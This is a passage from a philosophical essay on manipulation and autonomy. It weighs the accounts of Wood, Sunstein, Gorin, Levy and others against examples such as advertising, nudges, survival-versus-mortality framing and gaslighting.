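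Greenspan gives a less political example. At some faculty meetings, everyone is expected to announce their vote before the secret ballot. Perhaps nobody is orchestrating this, but it makes dissent harder for most people, and Greenspan thinks it compromises their autonomy.

This kind of influence can also shape a person's preferences more broadly, not just her vote. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) gives the example of someone whose family punished her whenever she sought anything for her own enjoyment. She now offers you an ornament, and she sincerely wants to give it away, even after reflecting on that wish. Taking it still seems wrong, though much less wrong than if you had threatened her. The case supports Wood's idea that an influence can compromise someone's choice even if nobody is manipulating her when she makes it. But it is hard to fit with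 the rest of his definition, because she endorses her way of choosing. He would have to say that her reflection is not yet lucid or free of error, and it is not obvious what error she is making.

Marcia Baron, another contributor to the collection, objects that coercion without a coercer is more naturally called force. Harrison adds that a barking dog may limit my freedom as much as a threatening man does if it makes me cross the road. But the man may have wronged me, and I lose a kind of dignity that the dog cannot take away. Harrison thinks the same is true of manipulation, so we lose something when other people control us that we don't lose when impersonal causes do.

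Wood can accept most of this. He does not intend his definition to determine who wronged whom. The man and the dog have both left me without an acceptable alternative, but the man has also done it deliberately, which is a reason to blame him. Wood could say that we need a word for what the two cases have in common.

This reply works better for coercion than for manipulation. People say that circumstances forced them to do something, but hardly anyone would say that hunger manipulated a shopper into buying too much food, even though hunger may well have disrupted the way of choosing that she would endorse with a clear head. Wood's language also suggests that an agent does the manipulating, since he describes manipulative "behavior" and his car has a driver.

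Wood would do better to restrict manipulation to influences that come from other people, including habits and institutions that nobody designed to manipulate anyone. Hunger would no longer count, but ideology and the faculty meeting still could. The restriction also fits his essay on propaganda, which describes a free life as "independent, not vulnerable to the control of others". It raises a problem for a Kantian, though, because only agents can show disrespect. If no one at the faculty meeting has been disrespectful, the objection has to be that the members are less free.

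With this restriction, Wood and Marcia Baron are fairly close. Baron requires an intention to influence, but it can be unconscious and need not be an intention to manipulate. Recklessness about the means is enough. Both accounts would fit Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. Wood and Baron disagree mainly about influences that no individual is responsible for. Benn and Lazar (2021) take a similar view to Wood's on that question in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, which examines the use of AI to analyse people's data and target interventions at them. They find that the charge of manipulation has more force as an objection to the whole structure than to particular interactions.

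### Advertising

Wood counts advertising among the kinds of communication that aim "to persuade rather than to convince, to manipulate rather than to reason". He uses "persuade" in a narrower sense than in "rational persuasion", and its contrast with "convince" goes back to Kant. For Kant, I am convinced when my grounds would be good enough for anyone who can reason, and merely persuaded when they depend on something peculiar to me. A table of fuel consumption gives every buyer the same ground for believing that a car is cheap to run, while a picture of the car outside a party may work only on viewers who are lonely or envious.

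Wood also objects that communication of this kind reinforces attitudes we ought to question. He develops the point through a dispute between W. E. B. Du Bois, who thought that propaganda in art could encourage self-respect among African Americans, and Alain Locke, who thought that all propaganda corrupts our thinking. Wood agrees with Du Bois that propaganda can be used for good, but he thinks Locke was right to worry, because persuasion has to work with concepts and attitudes people already have and cannot fundamentally change them. For example, an advertisement that sells cars as a mark of status works only on viewers who care about status, and it gives them no reason to ask whether they should.

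Wood criticizes advertising for what it aims to do, but he defines manipulation by what happens to the target. By that definition, an advertisement that tries to bypass people's judgement and fails has not manipulated them. Whether advertising manipulates people therefore depends on how well it works, and the evidence on that is disputed. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience. Michael Phillips later drew on a large body of empirical research to argue that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power. If they are right, Wood could still say that most advertising fails to reason with us, but he could not infer that most advertising manipulates us.

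### Is Kantian reason too cold?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a worry about relying too closely on Kant, who seems to have had a very intellectual conception of rational agency. If respecting people means treating them as agents of that kind, perhaps the only acceptable way to influence one another is by unemotional argument. A woman who begs her friend not to drive home drunk would then be failing to respect him, which is absurd.

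Kant did give emotion some role in moral action. He thought we have a duty not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because the sympathy we feel there can move us to do what the thought of duty might not. Wood goes further and says that emotions are an "essential part of our rational capacities". On his view, the woman who begs her friend not to drive may be engaging his reason by making him afraid, since he is in real danger.

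That answers the objection, but Wood still has to separate legitimate appeals to emotion from manipulative ones, and his clause about endorsement offers a way. Sunstein discusses a scene from the television series *Mad Men* in which an advertising man, Don Draper, pitches a Kodak slide projector as a time machine that takes us back to where we were loved. He treats the pitch as a mild and fairly benign form of manipulation. Wood could reasonably disagree, because people buy slide projectors largely to revisit family scenes, and a clear-headed buyer might well endorse letting nostalgia influence the decision. She would be less likely to endorse it if the same pictures were used to sell her a mortgage, because nostalgia, though equally strong in both cases, has less to do with the point of having a mortgage than with the point of owning a projector.

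### Buss on choice and courtship

Sarah Buss (2005) argues that our obligations not to manipulate or deceive one another have little to do with the value of autonomy. Manipulators do not take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually depend on it. She also thinks an autonomous person would not reject every manipulative influence, since manipulation is pervasive in human life and often benign or even valuable. Her most notable example is romantic love. A man who waits a day to answer a message so as not to seem too eager is managing the other person's feelings, and courtship might be much duller if everyone stopped doing this.

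Buss is right that the target still chooses, but Wood never denied it, since the car in his analogy runs on its own engine. Greenspan describes a psychology class that used its reactions to train a behaviourist professor to leave his favourite corner of the room. The professor could stand wherever he liked, but he did not know that the students had made it impossible for him to have both the corner and an appreciative audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that false beliefs may leave a person's values and powers of reasoning intact and still prevent her from achieving the ends she has chosen, which is plausibly a loss of autonomy.

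Greenspan goes further, arguing that a manipulator can violate your autonomy even when you see through him. She imagines a colleague who always asks for your agreement just before you have to teach, when he is agitated in a way that tends to be contagious. Eventually you notice and learn not to agree on the spot. Greenspan says you still have a complaint, because he distracted you while you were deliberating and failed to respect you as a reasoning agent. I expect many people would share her annoyance.

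Wood's definition supports her less here, because you kept choosing in a way you endorse and the colleague only tried to disrupt it.

Buss's claim about what an autonomous person would accept is more of a problem for Wood. Suppose that a clear-headed woman would be happy for a suitor to charm her. If the clause about endorsement is a further condition, his charm does not disrupt a way of choosing that she endorses, so it is not manipulation. Defenders of autonomy can make the weaker reply that tactics an autonomous person would accept are not wrongful. Wood's stronger reply, that such tactics are not manipulation, implies that people would reject every instance of manipulation if they thought clearly about how it worked. This brings his definition closer to a moralised one than he intended.

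Wood's definition is still not moralised, because people can reject a way of choosing and be grateful for the result. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving stops her by lying about where the partner now lives. She might later be very glad he did, without endorsing a way of choosing that depends on his lies. Irving manipulated her on Wood's definition, and he may have been right to, although it would have been better to find an honest way of helping.

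Greenspan offers a different explanation of why some manipulation seems harmless. She thinks the target's complaint is that someone has taken more than a fair share of power over their choice. We often give people some of this power, as when we expect a teacher to motivate us or a friend to cheer us up. Two people on a date also expect some charm from each other, but a man who invents a dead wife to win sympathy goes well beyond that. This is a plausible account of courtship, but it relies on what the two people could fairly expect, and Wood's definition does not mention fairness.

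Sophie Gibert (2023) would take the explanation further from rational agency. She argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. To make this convincing, she would need to identify such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation and give independent grounds for believing that right exists.

### Wood and Sunstein on a car advertisement

Sunstein is undecided about one of his examples, an advertisement in which a sleek, attractive couple get out of a new car on their way to a glamorous party. Viewers' deliberative capacities are "hardly on hold", but he thinks one could plausibly say that the advertisement does not engage them sufficiently. He adds that everyone knows car companies want to sell cars, and that existing conventions allow advertisements like this. The ethical objection becomes stronger if the advertiser has selfish or venal motives,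 and if he succeeds in getting around people's judgement.

Wood would be less reassured by the conventions. He thinks the prevalence of this kind of communication should make us ask what is wrong with modern society, so our familiarity with it is part of what worries him. But his definition does not condemn the advertisement in every case. A man might buy the car almost without thinking because he wants to look glamorous, and on a calm day he would cheerfully say that this is what he wants from a car. Sunstein's test may count the advertisement as manipulative because the man hardly deliberated. Wood's definition probably doesn't, unless the man is mistaken about what glamour is worth.

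Another man might spend weeks comparing prices and safety ratings, then choose between two similar cars because one of them feels right. He does not realise that the feeling comes from the advertisement, and would be embarrassed to learn this. Sunstein would find plenty of reflection here, though he could question whether it was the right kind. Wood can object more directly that the advertisement disrupted the way of choosing that this man would endorse. But that depends on how he would regard the feeling if he knew its source, and his embarrassment is only some evidence of that. He might decide on reflection that a pleasant association is as sensible a way as any to choose between two equally good cars.

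## Can a psychological mechanism show where reason is bypassed?

Sunstein and Wood both need a standard of good reasoning before they can decide whether an advertisement has manipulated someone into buying a car. They would not need one if psychologists could identify a kind of mental process that is not reasoning. We could then tell whether an influence bypassed someone's reason by finding out which process it worked through, just as a pharmacologist can find out which organ a drug acts on without knowing whether anyone should take it. Many writers on nudges have looked for such a process, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have not agreed on which mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

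### Influence without deliberation

Under the simplest test, an influence is manipulative if and only if it produces behaviour through a mechanism that does not require deliberation. Besides the imaginary subliminal advertisement, the usual examples are hypnosis and behavioural conditioning. Suppose a hypnotist could make a man sign any contract put in front of him whenever a bell rang. He would sign without weighing the terms, so we would not need to ask how well he had weighed them.

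This test takes "bypass" literally, so it misses all of Irving's tactics. It also includes influences that nobody would call manipulative. If you shout "Duck!" as a ball flies towards your friend's head, she will probably duck before she has had time to think. You meant to change what she did, and you succeeded without engaging her deliberation. The obvious reason this isn't manipulation is that ducking was the right response to the ball, but the test was meant to avoid assessing her response.

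### Unconscious motives

Eric Cave's account covers some people who do deliberate. In two papers that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Cave calls the things a person consciously favours "concerns" and the motives she is not conscious of "non-concern motives". He defines motive manipulation as influence that works by engaging non-concern motives.

Imagine a fundraiser who notices that a rich man still craves his late father's approval, though the man would sincerely deny it. The fundraiser copies the father's manner and looks faintly disappointed by the first cheque. The man doubles it, telling himself that the charity is well run. Because he has deliberated, the previous test would not count this as manipulation. Cave's account explains what seems wrong, which is that the man was moved by something he never had a chance to consider.

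Most of Irving's tactics don't fit this pattern, because Tonya knows that she would rather not feel guilty or lose her friends. Cave can accept this, since he does not claim that all manipulation is motive manipulation. But an unconscious motive can be a good one, which is a harder problem for anyone who wants to use his idea to locate bypass. Suppose a woman misses her late mother more than she realises. A friend sees this and suggests a weekend in the town where the mother grew up, and the woman agrees, thinking only that it would be nice to get away. The friend has knowingly engaged a motive that the woman is unaware of, but most people would call this tact rather than manipulation.

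The friend and the fundraiser rely on the same kind of mechanism. The difference seems to be that missing your mother is a good reason to visit her home town, but craving your father's approval is not much of a reason to give money to a particular charity.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. On their account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, you manipulate someone when you influence them in a way they are not consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". Gaslighting fits this account well. If Irving moves Tonya's keys and then denies it, she starts to doubt her memory, and she would stop doubting it if she knew what he was doing. The account also explains why manipulation would threaten autonomy if autonomy requires people to reflect critically on what moves them,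 since they cannot reflect on an influence they cannot notice.

But people usually do notice nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator need only hide his intentions. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that they use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. This describes Iago well but fits a teenager who nags for a new phone poorly, because the parent knows what the teenager wants. It would be strange if the nagging became manipulative only once the teenager could plausibly deny wanting the phone.

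Douglas's *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* cites a field experiment that gives some evidence of how hidden an ordinary nudge is. Floor Kroese and colleagues rearranged the food on sale at a railway station to make the healthier items more prominent, and only 3 of the 91 people exposed to the nudge correctly identified it afterwards. The other 88 were presumably unaware of it, but they may have been able to notice it easily, since the food was in plain view. Whether they could depends on how much attention we can expect hungry travellers to pay to the way food is arranged, so "easily" raises the same difficulty as Sunstein's "sufficiently".

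Kroese and colleagues also found that the nudge worked equally well when they disclosed why they had arranged the food that way. Alan Strudler had suggested that it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour only because the person is unaware of it. The rearranged shelf does not meet that condition, because it also worked on people who had been told its purpose. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, the arrangement may be manipulative only until someone puts up a notice explaining it to travellers.

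A notice certainly affects whether the shop is dealing openly with its customers. It seems to have less effect on whether the shelf bypasses their reason, because it made no measurable difference to what they bought. This isn't conclusive, since customers who read a notice might reach the same choice through a different mental process. But it suggests that concealment is often objectionable in itself, whatever process the concealed influence triggers.

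### Automatic thinking

Psychologists often distinguish automatic processes, which are fast, effortless and typically unconscious, from reflective ones, which are slow, effortful and typically conscious. This suggests a test on which an influence bypasses reason if and only if it works through automatic processes. Neil Levy's *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) discusses an example that seems to support this test. Candidates listed first on a ballot paper gain a small advantage. The order is usually alphabetical or drawn by lot, so it has nothing to do with how good the candidates are. If an official put an ally at the top to win a few more votes, it would be natural to complain that he was bypassing the voters' judgement.

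An applicant who wears a suit to an interview poses a problem for the test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, dressing up once gives an interviewer little rational basis for judging what the applicant is like day to day. The good impression may form in seconds and without effort, but it seems odd to call the suit manipulative. Graphic warnings about smoking raise the same problem, since the fear they cause can be just as quick and effortless. The test also implies that Gorin's candidate who quotes Scripture is not manipulating religious voters if they think slowly and carefully about what his quotations show.

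Automatic processes can also be intelligent. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, illustrate this with a drawing of two tables. The two tabletops have the same dimensions on the page, but one looks longer and narrower, even after you have measured them. The illusion arises because the visual system treats certain cues as signs of depth, which they usually are outside drawings. A patient who went blind at the age of three and regained sight through surgery forty years later does not see the illusion. This patient judges the drawing correctly because they have trouble interpreting what their eyes take in.

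### Survival and mortality frames

Framing effects are a good test of these proposals because they seem to have every feature the proposals pick out. People respond to a frame quickly and without noticing its influence, and their responses look irrational because they differ between two frames that describe the same facts.

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some were shown the outcomes as chances of living, and others were shown the same outcomes as chances of dying.

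Tversky and Kahneman (1986) reproduce the wording in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. In the survival frame, people read that of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 are alive after five. For radiation, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. In the mortality frame, people read that 10 surgical patients die during or soon after the operation, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of the fifth, against 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Anyone can convert one set of figures into the other by subtracting each from 100.

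Of the 247 people who saw the survival frame, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who saw the mortality frame. Most people in each group favoured surgery, but the wording seems to have determined the preference of roughly a quarter of people. The effect was at least as large among experienced physicians and business students trained in statistics as among patients.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of the result is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that a given difference matters less the further it is from that point. In the mortality frame, radiation reduces immediate deaths from 10 to 0, which feels like a large improvement. In the survival frame, it raises immediate survivors from 90 to 100, which feels like a much smaller one. Tversky and Kahneman regard the effect as a clear violation of invariance, the principle that different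 descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference.

Later studies mostly agree on the direction of the effect, but not on its size. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival figures, with or without mortality figures, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality figures. If seeing both makes people better informed, then the mortality frame, rather than the survival frame, led people away from what they would otherwise have chosen. The evidence from questionnaires is weaker. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* reports that some earlier comparisons of survival and mortality wording found no significant effect and others found a small one.

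### What a choice of words can tell the listener

The charge of irrationality assumes that the two frames give people the same information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that two frames can entail each other without giving the same information. Frames are information equivalent, in their sense, only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses.

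Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of minced beef, which people rate more highly when the label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat". The usual explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. But a speaker who calls the beef 75% lean may also imply that beef is typically less lean than this, and a listener who notices this has learned something useful about the beef. Similarly, a surgeon who says that 90 out of 100 patients survive an operation may be telling you that this is a good survival rate, or that she thinks you should have the operation.

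If frames work this way, people who respond to them are treating a speaker's choice of words as evidence, which is reasonable. They may do this automatically and be unable to explain it afterwards. Under the automatic-thinking test, their response would still count as bypassing reason.

The argument shows that a frame can carry information, but not that this explains the 1982 results. The researchers varied the frame for the experiment, so it was not a sign of what any doctor recommended. Participants might have taken it as one out of habit, as people do with the cues in the drawing of the tables. But experienced physicians, who might be expected to rely less on hints about whether a survival rate is good, were as susceptible as the other participants.

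Another defence of the participants does not depend on hints. McKenzie and colleagues point out that invariance is compelling only if people have complete preferences, meaning that for any two options they either prefer one or are exactly indifferent. Many of us have no settled view on whether to accept a 10% risk of dying in or soon after an operation for a 12-point higher chance of being alive in five years. Someone whose values don't settle the matter makes no mistake by choosing surgery under one description and radiation under another. McKenzie and colleagues also report that participants in recent studies often saw nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different frames, and that hearing arguments on both sides did little to change their minds.

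Other framing effects are much harder to defend. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and make a choice in each. The first was between a sure gain of 240 dollars and a 25% chance of gaining 1,000. The second was between a sure loss of 750 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 1,000. 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 760. The opposite choices, which only 3% made, give a 25% chance of winning 250 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 750, so they are 10 dollars better whatever happens. When people see the combined figures, they always pick the better option, and they are very surprised by their earlier choices.

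It is reasonable to call this a mistake because nobody wants to be 10 dollars worse off for nothing, and a casino that designed its games around it could be accused of manipulation. But the process can't be distinguished from the response to "75% lean" by its speed or by people's unawareness of it.

Sunstein's point that some default is unavoidable applies to frames too, and defenders of nudges sometimes conclude that deliberate framing cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse him. An accidental bump might have pushed the rival out with the same force, so the mechanism alone may not show whether an influence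 is manipulative.

### Do nudges give people reasons?

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy takes the idea that frames carry information much further, arguing that well-designed nudges present reasons to mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. Levy therefore rejects the claim that nudges bypass our reasoning, which critics of nudges make and defenders often accept when they reply that something will bypass it anyway.

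He defines a reason as a consideration that counts for or against an action or belief, and a reasoning mechanism as one whose proper function is to respond appropriately to such considerations. He sees no grounds for restricting reasoning mechanisms to conscious thought. When an employer makes one pension plan the default, or a canteen puts salad at eye level, people tend to treat that option as a recommendation. Following a recommendation is often sensible, especially if you are tired or know little about the subject.

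Levy applies this to an experiment in which lung specialists read about a patient and decided whether a CT scan was needed. When the decision was left to them, 54% ordered one. When they read that another doctor had already ordered it, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, because the clinical facts were the same in both cases. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's opinion is itself evidence about what the patient needs. That seems right, so the specialists may have been reasoning well when they deferred to the default.

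Levy does not think all nudges are harmless. A designer can choose a bad default or a misleading frame, but he compares this to lying, which gives someone's reasoning a bad input without bypassing it. Even the voter who favours the first name on the ballot may be using a mechanism that responds to recommendations, and it misfires because the order is not a recommendation. If he is right, hardly any nudges bypass reason, and the objectionable ones subvert it.

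Douglas makes the best reply. He accepts that nudges typically express recommendations, but doubts that people typically recognise them. Imagine someone who, whenever she finds a receipt on the pavement, assumes that a stranger dropped it to recommend the shop. If a stranger one day really does this, she still hasn't recognised the recommendation, because she would have seen one anyway. Douglas thinks that people who reach for food at eye level may be similar. If they were responding to the canteen staff's intentions, the nudge should work better when the staff explain them, but in most studies that have examined this, it does not.

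This evidence is weaker than it looks, since an explanation adds little if people already assume that prominent food is recommended food. Researchers could learn more by telling some customers that the food had been arranged at random and checking whether they still preferred what was at eye level. If they did, that would count heavily against Levy's account. The size of the effect is also in doubt. Leonard Dung argues in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* that nudges work much less well than people have assumed, once we allow for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But a nudge that influences only a few people could still bypass their reason.

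Levy could instead say that a nudge gives people a reason if it expresses that they have one and their response is sensitive to whether they have it. Perhaps displaying salad prominently makes people consider what they ought to eat, and those with no reason to eat salad ignore it. Douglas considers this the more promising version, but thinks some interventions that act directly on the brain would also count as giving reasons.

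He imagines a prison canteen so cool that the prisoners drink too little water. The staff spray a hormone into the air that makes people thirsty. They tell the prisoners what they are doing and why, but nobody can avoid the spray, because there is nowhere else to eat. If the hormone also has a stronger effect on more dehydrated prisoners, the staff are in effect expressing that the prisoners have reason to drink, and the prisoners respond in proportion to how much reason they have. By the revised standard, the spray gives them a reason. Yet it is doubtful that drugging people without their consent treats them as rational agents.

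A defender of nudges could accept the result and say that the spray is wrong for a different reason, such as the prisoners' right to decide what enters their bodies. Douglas allows that the spray may violate such a right. But the defender could no longer object that the spray bypasses the prisoners' reason, which was the most natural objection to drugging people. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, raises a further worry for Levy. People can reason well when others nudge them, because many of their rules of thumb are good, but a designer can use that good reasoning to steer them towards the designer's own ends.

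Andreas Schmidt, whose defence of nudging Douglas also examines, tries to explain what makes this kind of reasoning good. For Schmidt, a way of deciding is rational in a given environment to the extent that it reliably helps people achieve their ends there. It can be fast, unconscious and based on only some of the facts. Douglas describes prisoners who want to live to see their grandchildren, and agrees that putting healthy food at eye level probably makes their choices more rational in this sense.

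But another prisoner might have no grandchildren and a very long sentence, and pudding might be the best part of his day. The same shelf makes him slightly worse at getting what he wants. A psychologist who studied the two men could find that they noticed the salad equally quickly, were equally unaware of why they took it, and took it through the same process. On Schmidt's account, the nudge improved one man's decision and damaged the other's. Someone who thinks it improved both, because the second man ought to care more about his health, disagrees with Schmidt about what counts as a reason. Further study of how the men chose their lunch would not settle that disagreement.

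## Whose standard of good reasoning decides?

If we judge each man's choice of lunch by his own ends, the salad shelf in the prison canteen improves one man's choice and worsens another's. If everyone has good reason to look after their health, it improves both. Anyone who defines manipulation as subverting reason has to choose between such standards. Gorin approaches the choice by asking what the rational capacities are for. On this approach, an influence subverts them when it keeps them from fulfilling their function, whichever mental process it works through.

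Gorin arrives at this idea because a simpler one, that a manipulator subverts your reason by producing a state of mind that interferes with it, doesn't cover every case. It fits officials who stir up fear before they present their security bill, but some manipulators only exploit a flaw that is already there.

In a case that Gorin calls Futile Treatment, Dr. Rasmussin has a ninety-year-old patient, Ms. Jackson, who he thinks has at most six months to live. One of her ailments is curable and not life-threatening, but the treatment is expensive and scarce, and he thinks a younger or healthier patient should have it. Ms. Jackson believes that no attempt to improve her health or extend her life is futile, and she insists on the treatment. He does not intend to provide it, but he does not want to hurt her by explaining why. So he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, instead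 of telling her that 90% do. She decides that it is too risky and refuses it.

The usual defences of people who respond to frames do not help much here. Ms. Jackson has very definite views about medical treatment, so her values do not leave the matter open. She might reasonably infer from the mortality figure that her doctor thinks the treatment too dangerous for her, but she would be wrong, because his real objection is that the treatment would be wasted on her.

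Gorin offers two definitions of subversion that could explain what the doctor did. On the narrow definition, the function of your rational capacities is to help you achieve your ends, given the beliefs, values and preferences you already have. Someone subverts those capacities by changing your behaviour through a process that keeps them from serving that function. The wide definition differs only in the function it assigns to them, which is to guide you towards behaviour "supported by whatever reasons there are", whether or not those reasons play any part in your thinking.

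The two definitions lead to different verdicts on another of Gorin's cases, Lucrative Suicide. After long reflection, Jacques has concluded that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. He does believe in God. His cousin James stands to inherit money when Jacques dies. James finds the most powerful arguments against theism and presents them to Jacques, hoping that he will accept them and kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over, accepts them and kills himself.

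James exploited no bias, and Jacques acted on what he believed, so James did not subvert Jacques's reason by the narrow definition. He may have subverted it by the wide definition, because losing his faith may have given Jacques a motive for suicide but not a reason that justified it.

Gorin's definitions base the standard of good reasoning on the target's present attitudes and on objective reasons. Other writers base it on what the target would endorse after idealised reflection, or on the influencer's own view of how the target ought to think. The four standards lead to different verdicts on the two cases.

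| Standard | Futile Treatment | Lucrative Suicide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's present beliefs and values | Subversion: she wants the treatment, and the frame puts her off it | No subversion: his suicide follows from what he believes | Earlier manipulation may have produced those beliefs and values |
| What the target would endorse after idealised reflection | Subversion, if she would reject being swayed by the wording | Depends on whether his view of a godless life would survive the reflection | The reflection must itself be free of manipulation |
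| The influencer's own standards | Manipulation, if the doctor thinks she is giving the risk too much weight | Depends on whether James thinks suicide is a sensible response to atheism | A sincere fanatic does not manipulate anyone |
| Objective reasons | Depends on whether other patients' needs give her a reason to refuse | Subversion, if he has good reason to live | Someone has to say which reasons count |

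Only the first standard decides both cases without further information, and its verdict on Jacques is hard to accept.

### The target's present beliefs and values

This standard is attractive because it leaves people's aims up to them. We can see that Ms. Jackson's doctor has thwarted her without thinking that she is right to want the treatment. If the treatment killed her, she would lose at most six months, so a 10% risk of death shortens her life by no more than about 18 days on average. Someone who values her health as much as she does could easily accept that loss for a cure. Hearing the mortality figure made her decide against the treatment, although the survival figure would have given her the same information about the risk.

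A frame can also help people act on their values. A doctor might use one to get a severely depressed patient to make a decision that fits her considered judgements but that her illness makes difficult. The frame leads her to the decision she would reach through her rational capacities if she were well. Gorin thinks this doctor still manipulates the patient, though not wrongly. If Gorin is right, the narrow definition leaves out some manipulation, but people could reasonably disagree about whether to call this manipulation.

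Jacques is a harder case for the standard. Before James spoke to him, he believed in God and had, as he saw it, every reason to live. The standard does not protect him on the basis of those earlier beliefs, because if it did, every argument that changed someone's mind would subvert that person's reason. Jacques used his ability to revise his beliefs, which is one of the rational capacities.

The standard also takes people's values as given, however they acquired them. In Mele's example, the dean's psychologists installed new priorities in Beth, an academic. By this standard, a worried friend who uses a misleading frame to get her to take a holiday subverts her reason, but if the dean reminds her of a deadline so that she will cancel the holiday, he is helping her achieve her ends and we have no grounds to object. Gaslighting raises the same problem without any brainwashing. Once Irving has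 convinced Tonya that her memory is unreliable, relying on his is sensible given what she now believes.

### What the target would endorse on reflection

We could try to correct for this by asking how people came by their attitudes and whether they would accept the process if they thought about it. Wood's clause about lucid and error-free thinking suggests this kind of question, and Aylsworth asks it about advertising in *Autonomy and Manipulation*.

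Robert Arrington argued that a desire produced by an advertisement is your own if you approve of having it, and that people mostly do approve, since they keep buying the same products without regret. Roger Crisp replied that most people also want not to be manipulated, so a desire that an advertiser creates by manipulation will always conflict with something else they want. Aylsworth prefers John Christman's test, which looks at the history of the desire. A desire is autonomous if you did not resist its development when you paid attention to the process, or would not have resisted if you had paid attention. Your reflection on the process must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception.

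Aylsworth applies the test to two people who get their news from social media. Maya's sites show her stories and advertisements that play on her unconscious fears, and she buys things she does not need. Ricardo has told his favourite site that he wants to read a wide range of views, but he keeps going back to a few partisan outlets. He also has a strong, unconscious desire for sex appeal. The site shows him advertisements that subtly suggest that reading more widely will make him more attractive, and he starts to do so. Maya would resist the process that led to her purchases if she understood it. Ricardo might not, because the site was helping him do what he had said he wanted, although Aylsworth allows that he might find the method repugnant.

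Aylsworth still calls what the site did to Ricardo manipulation, and uses the test to decide whether it violated his autonomy. On one reading of Wood's definition, Ricardo's approval would mean that the site had not manipulated him. On either view, the standard comes from Ricardo's own reflection on the whole process, not just from what he wants today.

Ms. Jackson would almost certainly reject her doctor's method if she knew that he had picked the mortality figure to put her off. It is less clear what Jacques would reject. He attended to the arguments as James presented them, and they convinced him. If he had known about the inheritance, he might have been furious with James, but he could still have lost his faith, because an argument is no worse when the person who offers it is greedy.

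This standard faces its greatest difficulty when an influence also shapes the reflection. According to Aylsworth, Richard Lippke argued that advertising encourages people to accept a consumer lifestyle uncritically, as well as to want particular products. A shopper who asks whether she really wants a new car may then rely on ideas about happiness that she also got from advertisements. Her approval of the desire may therefore be an effect of the influence we are trying to assess. We will want to exclude this kind of reflection, but if we exclude it because advertisers have manipulated it, our definition of manipulation is circular. Asking whether she approves of her approval does not help, since advertisers could have influenced that too.

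We can avoid part of this circle by requiring that reflection be informed. Informed reflection will undo the effects of most lies, and we can say so without calling the lies manipulation. Tonya would trust her memory again if she learned that Irving had been moving her keys. We can also exclude reflection by people who are drunk, exhausted or terrified, since we can name those conditions without mentioning manipulation. But the shopper may be sober and well rested, and know a good deal about how advertising works. She got her sense of what matters in life from the advertisements, and she uses it to judge everything else she knows.

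Aylsworth suggests that a brainwashed member of a cult might fail the test because her reflection is self-deceived or not even minimally rational. Perhaps she would, but a cult member can also be consistent, understand the cult's methods and be grateful for them. Sneddon, another critic of advertising, wanted a stronger requirement. He thought that people can evaluate their lives well only if they are open to other ways of living and have the concepts to describe them, and that consumerism damages both. Cunningham objected that almost any ideology, including Catholicism, would then undermine a person's autonomy. Aylsworth answers on Sneddon's behalf that holding an ideology does not undermine autonomy, and that what matters is whether the person holds it autonomously. That is a sensible answer, but we still have to say which ways of acquiring a belief are autonomous.

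The circularity is less of a problem when an influence affects only a small part of someone's outlook. Nobody suspects that Dr. Rasmussin produced Ms. Jackson's views on medicine, so she can use those views to judge what he did. Someone who has lived in a cult since birth may have no views independent of the cult with which to judge it.

### The influencer's own standards

Another way to avoid the problem is to ask what the influencer thought he was doing. Claudia Mills says that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons "disguised as good". Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) takes a similar approach but applies it to more than reasons. It describes belief, desire and emotion as psychological levers with ideal settings. Ideally, our beliefs are true and we attend to the relevant ones. We most want to do what we believe we have most reason to do. Our emotions suit the situation and draw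 our attention to what is important in it. For Noggle, to act manipulatively is to try to move someone's levers away from these settings.

In one of Noggle's examples, a couple called Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns deciding where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, and she wants Lebanese food. Hansel wants Chinese food, so he sulks. He is trying to make his preference count for more in her decision than it should. He is not trying to change any of her beliefs, because she already knows what he wants.

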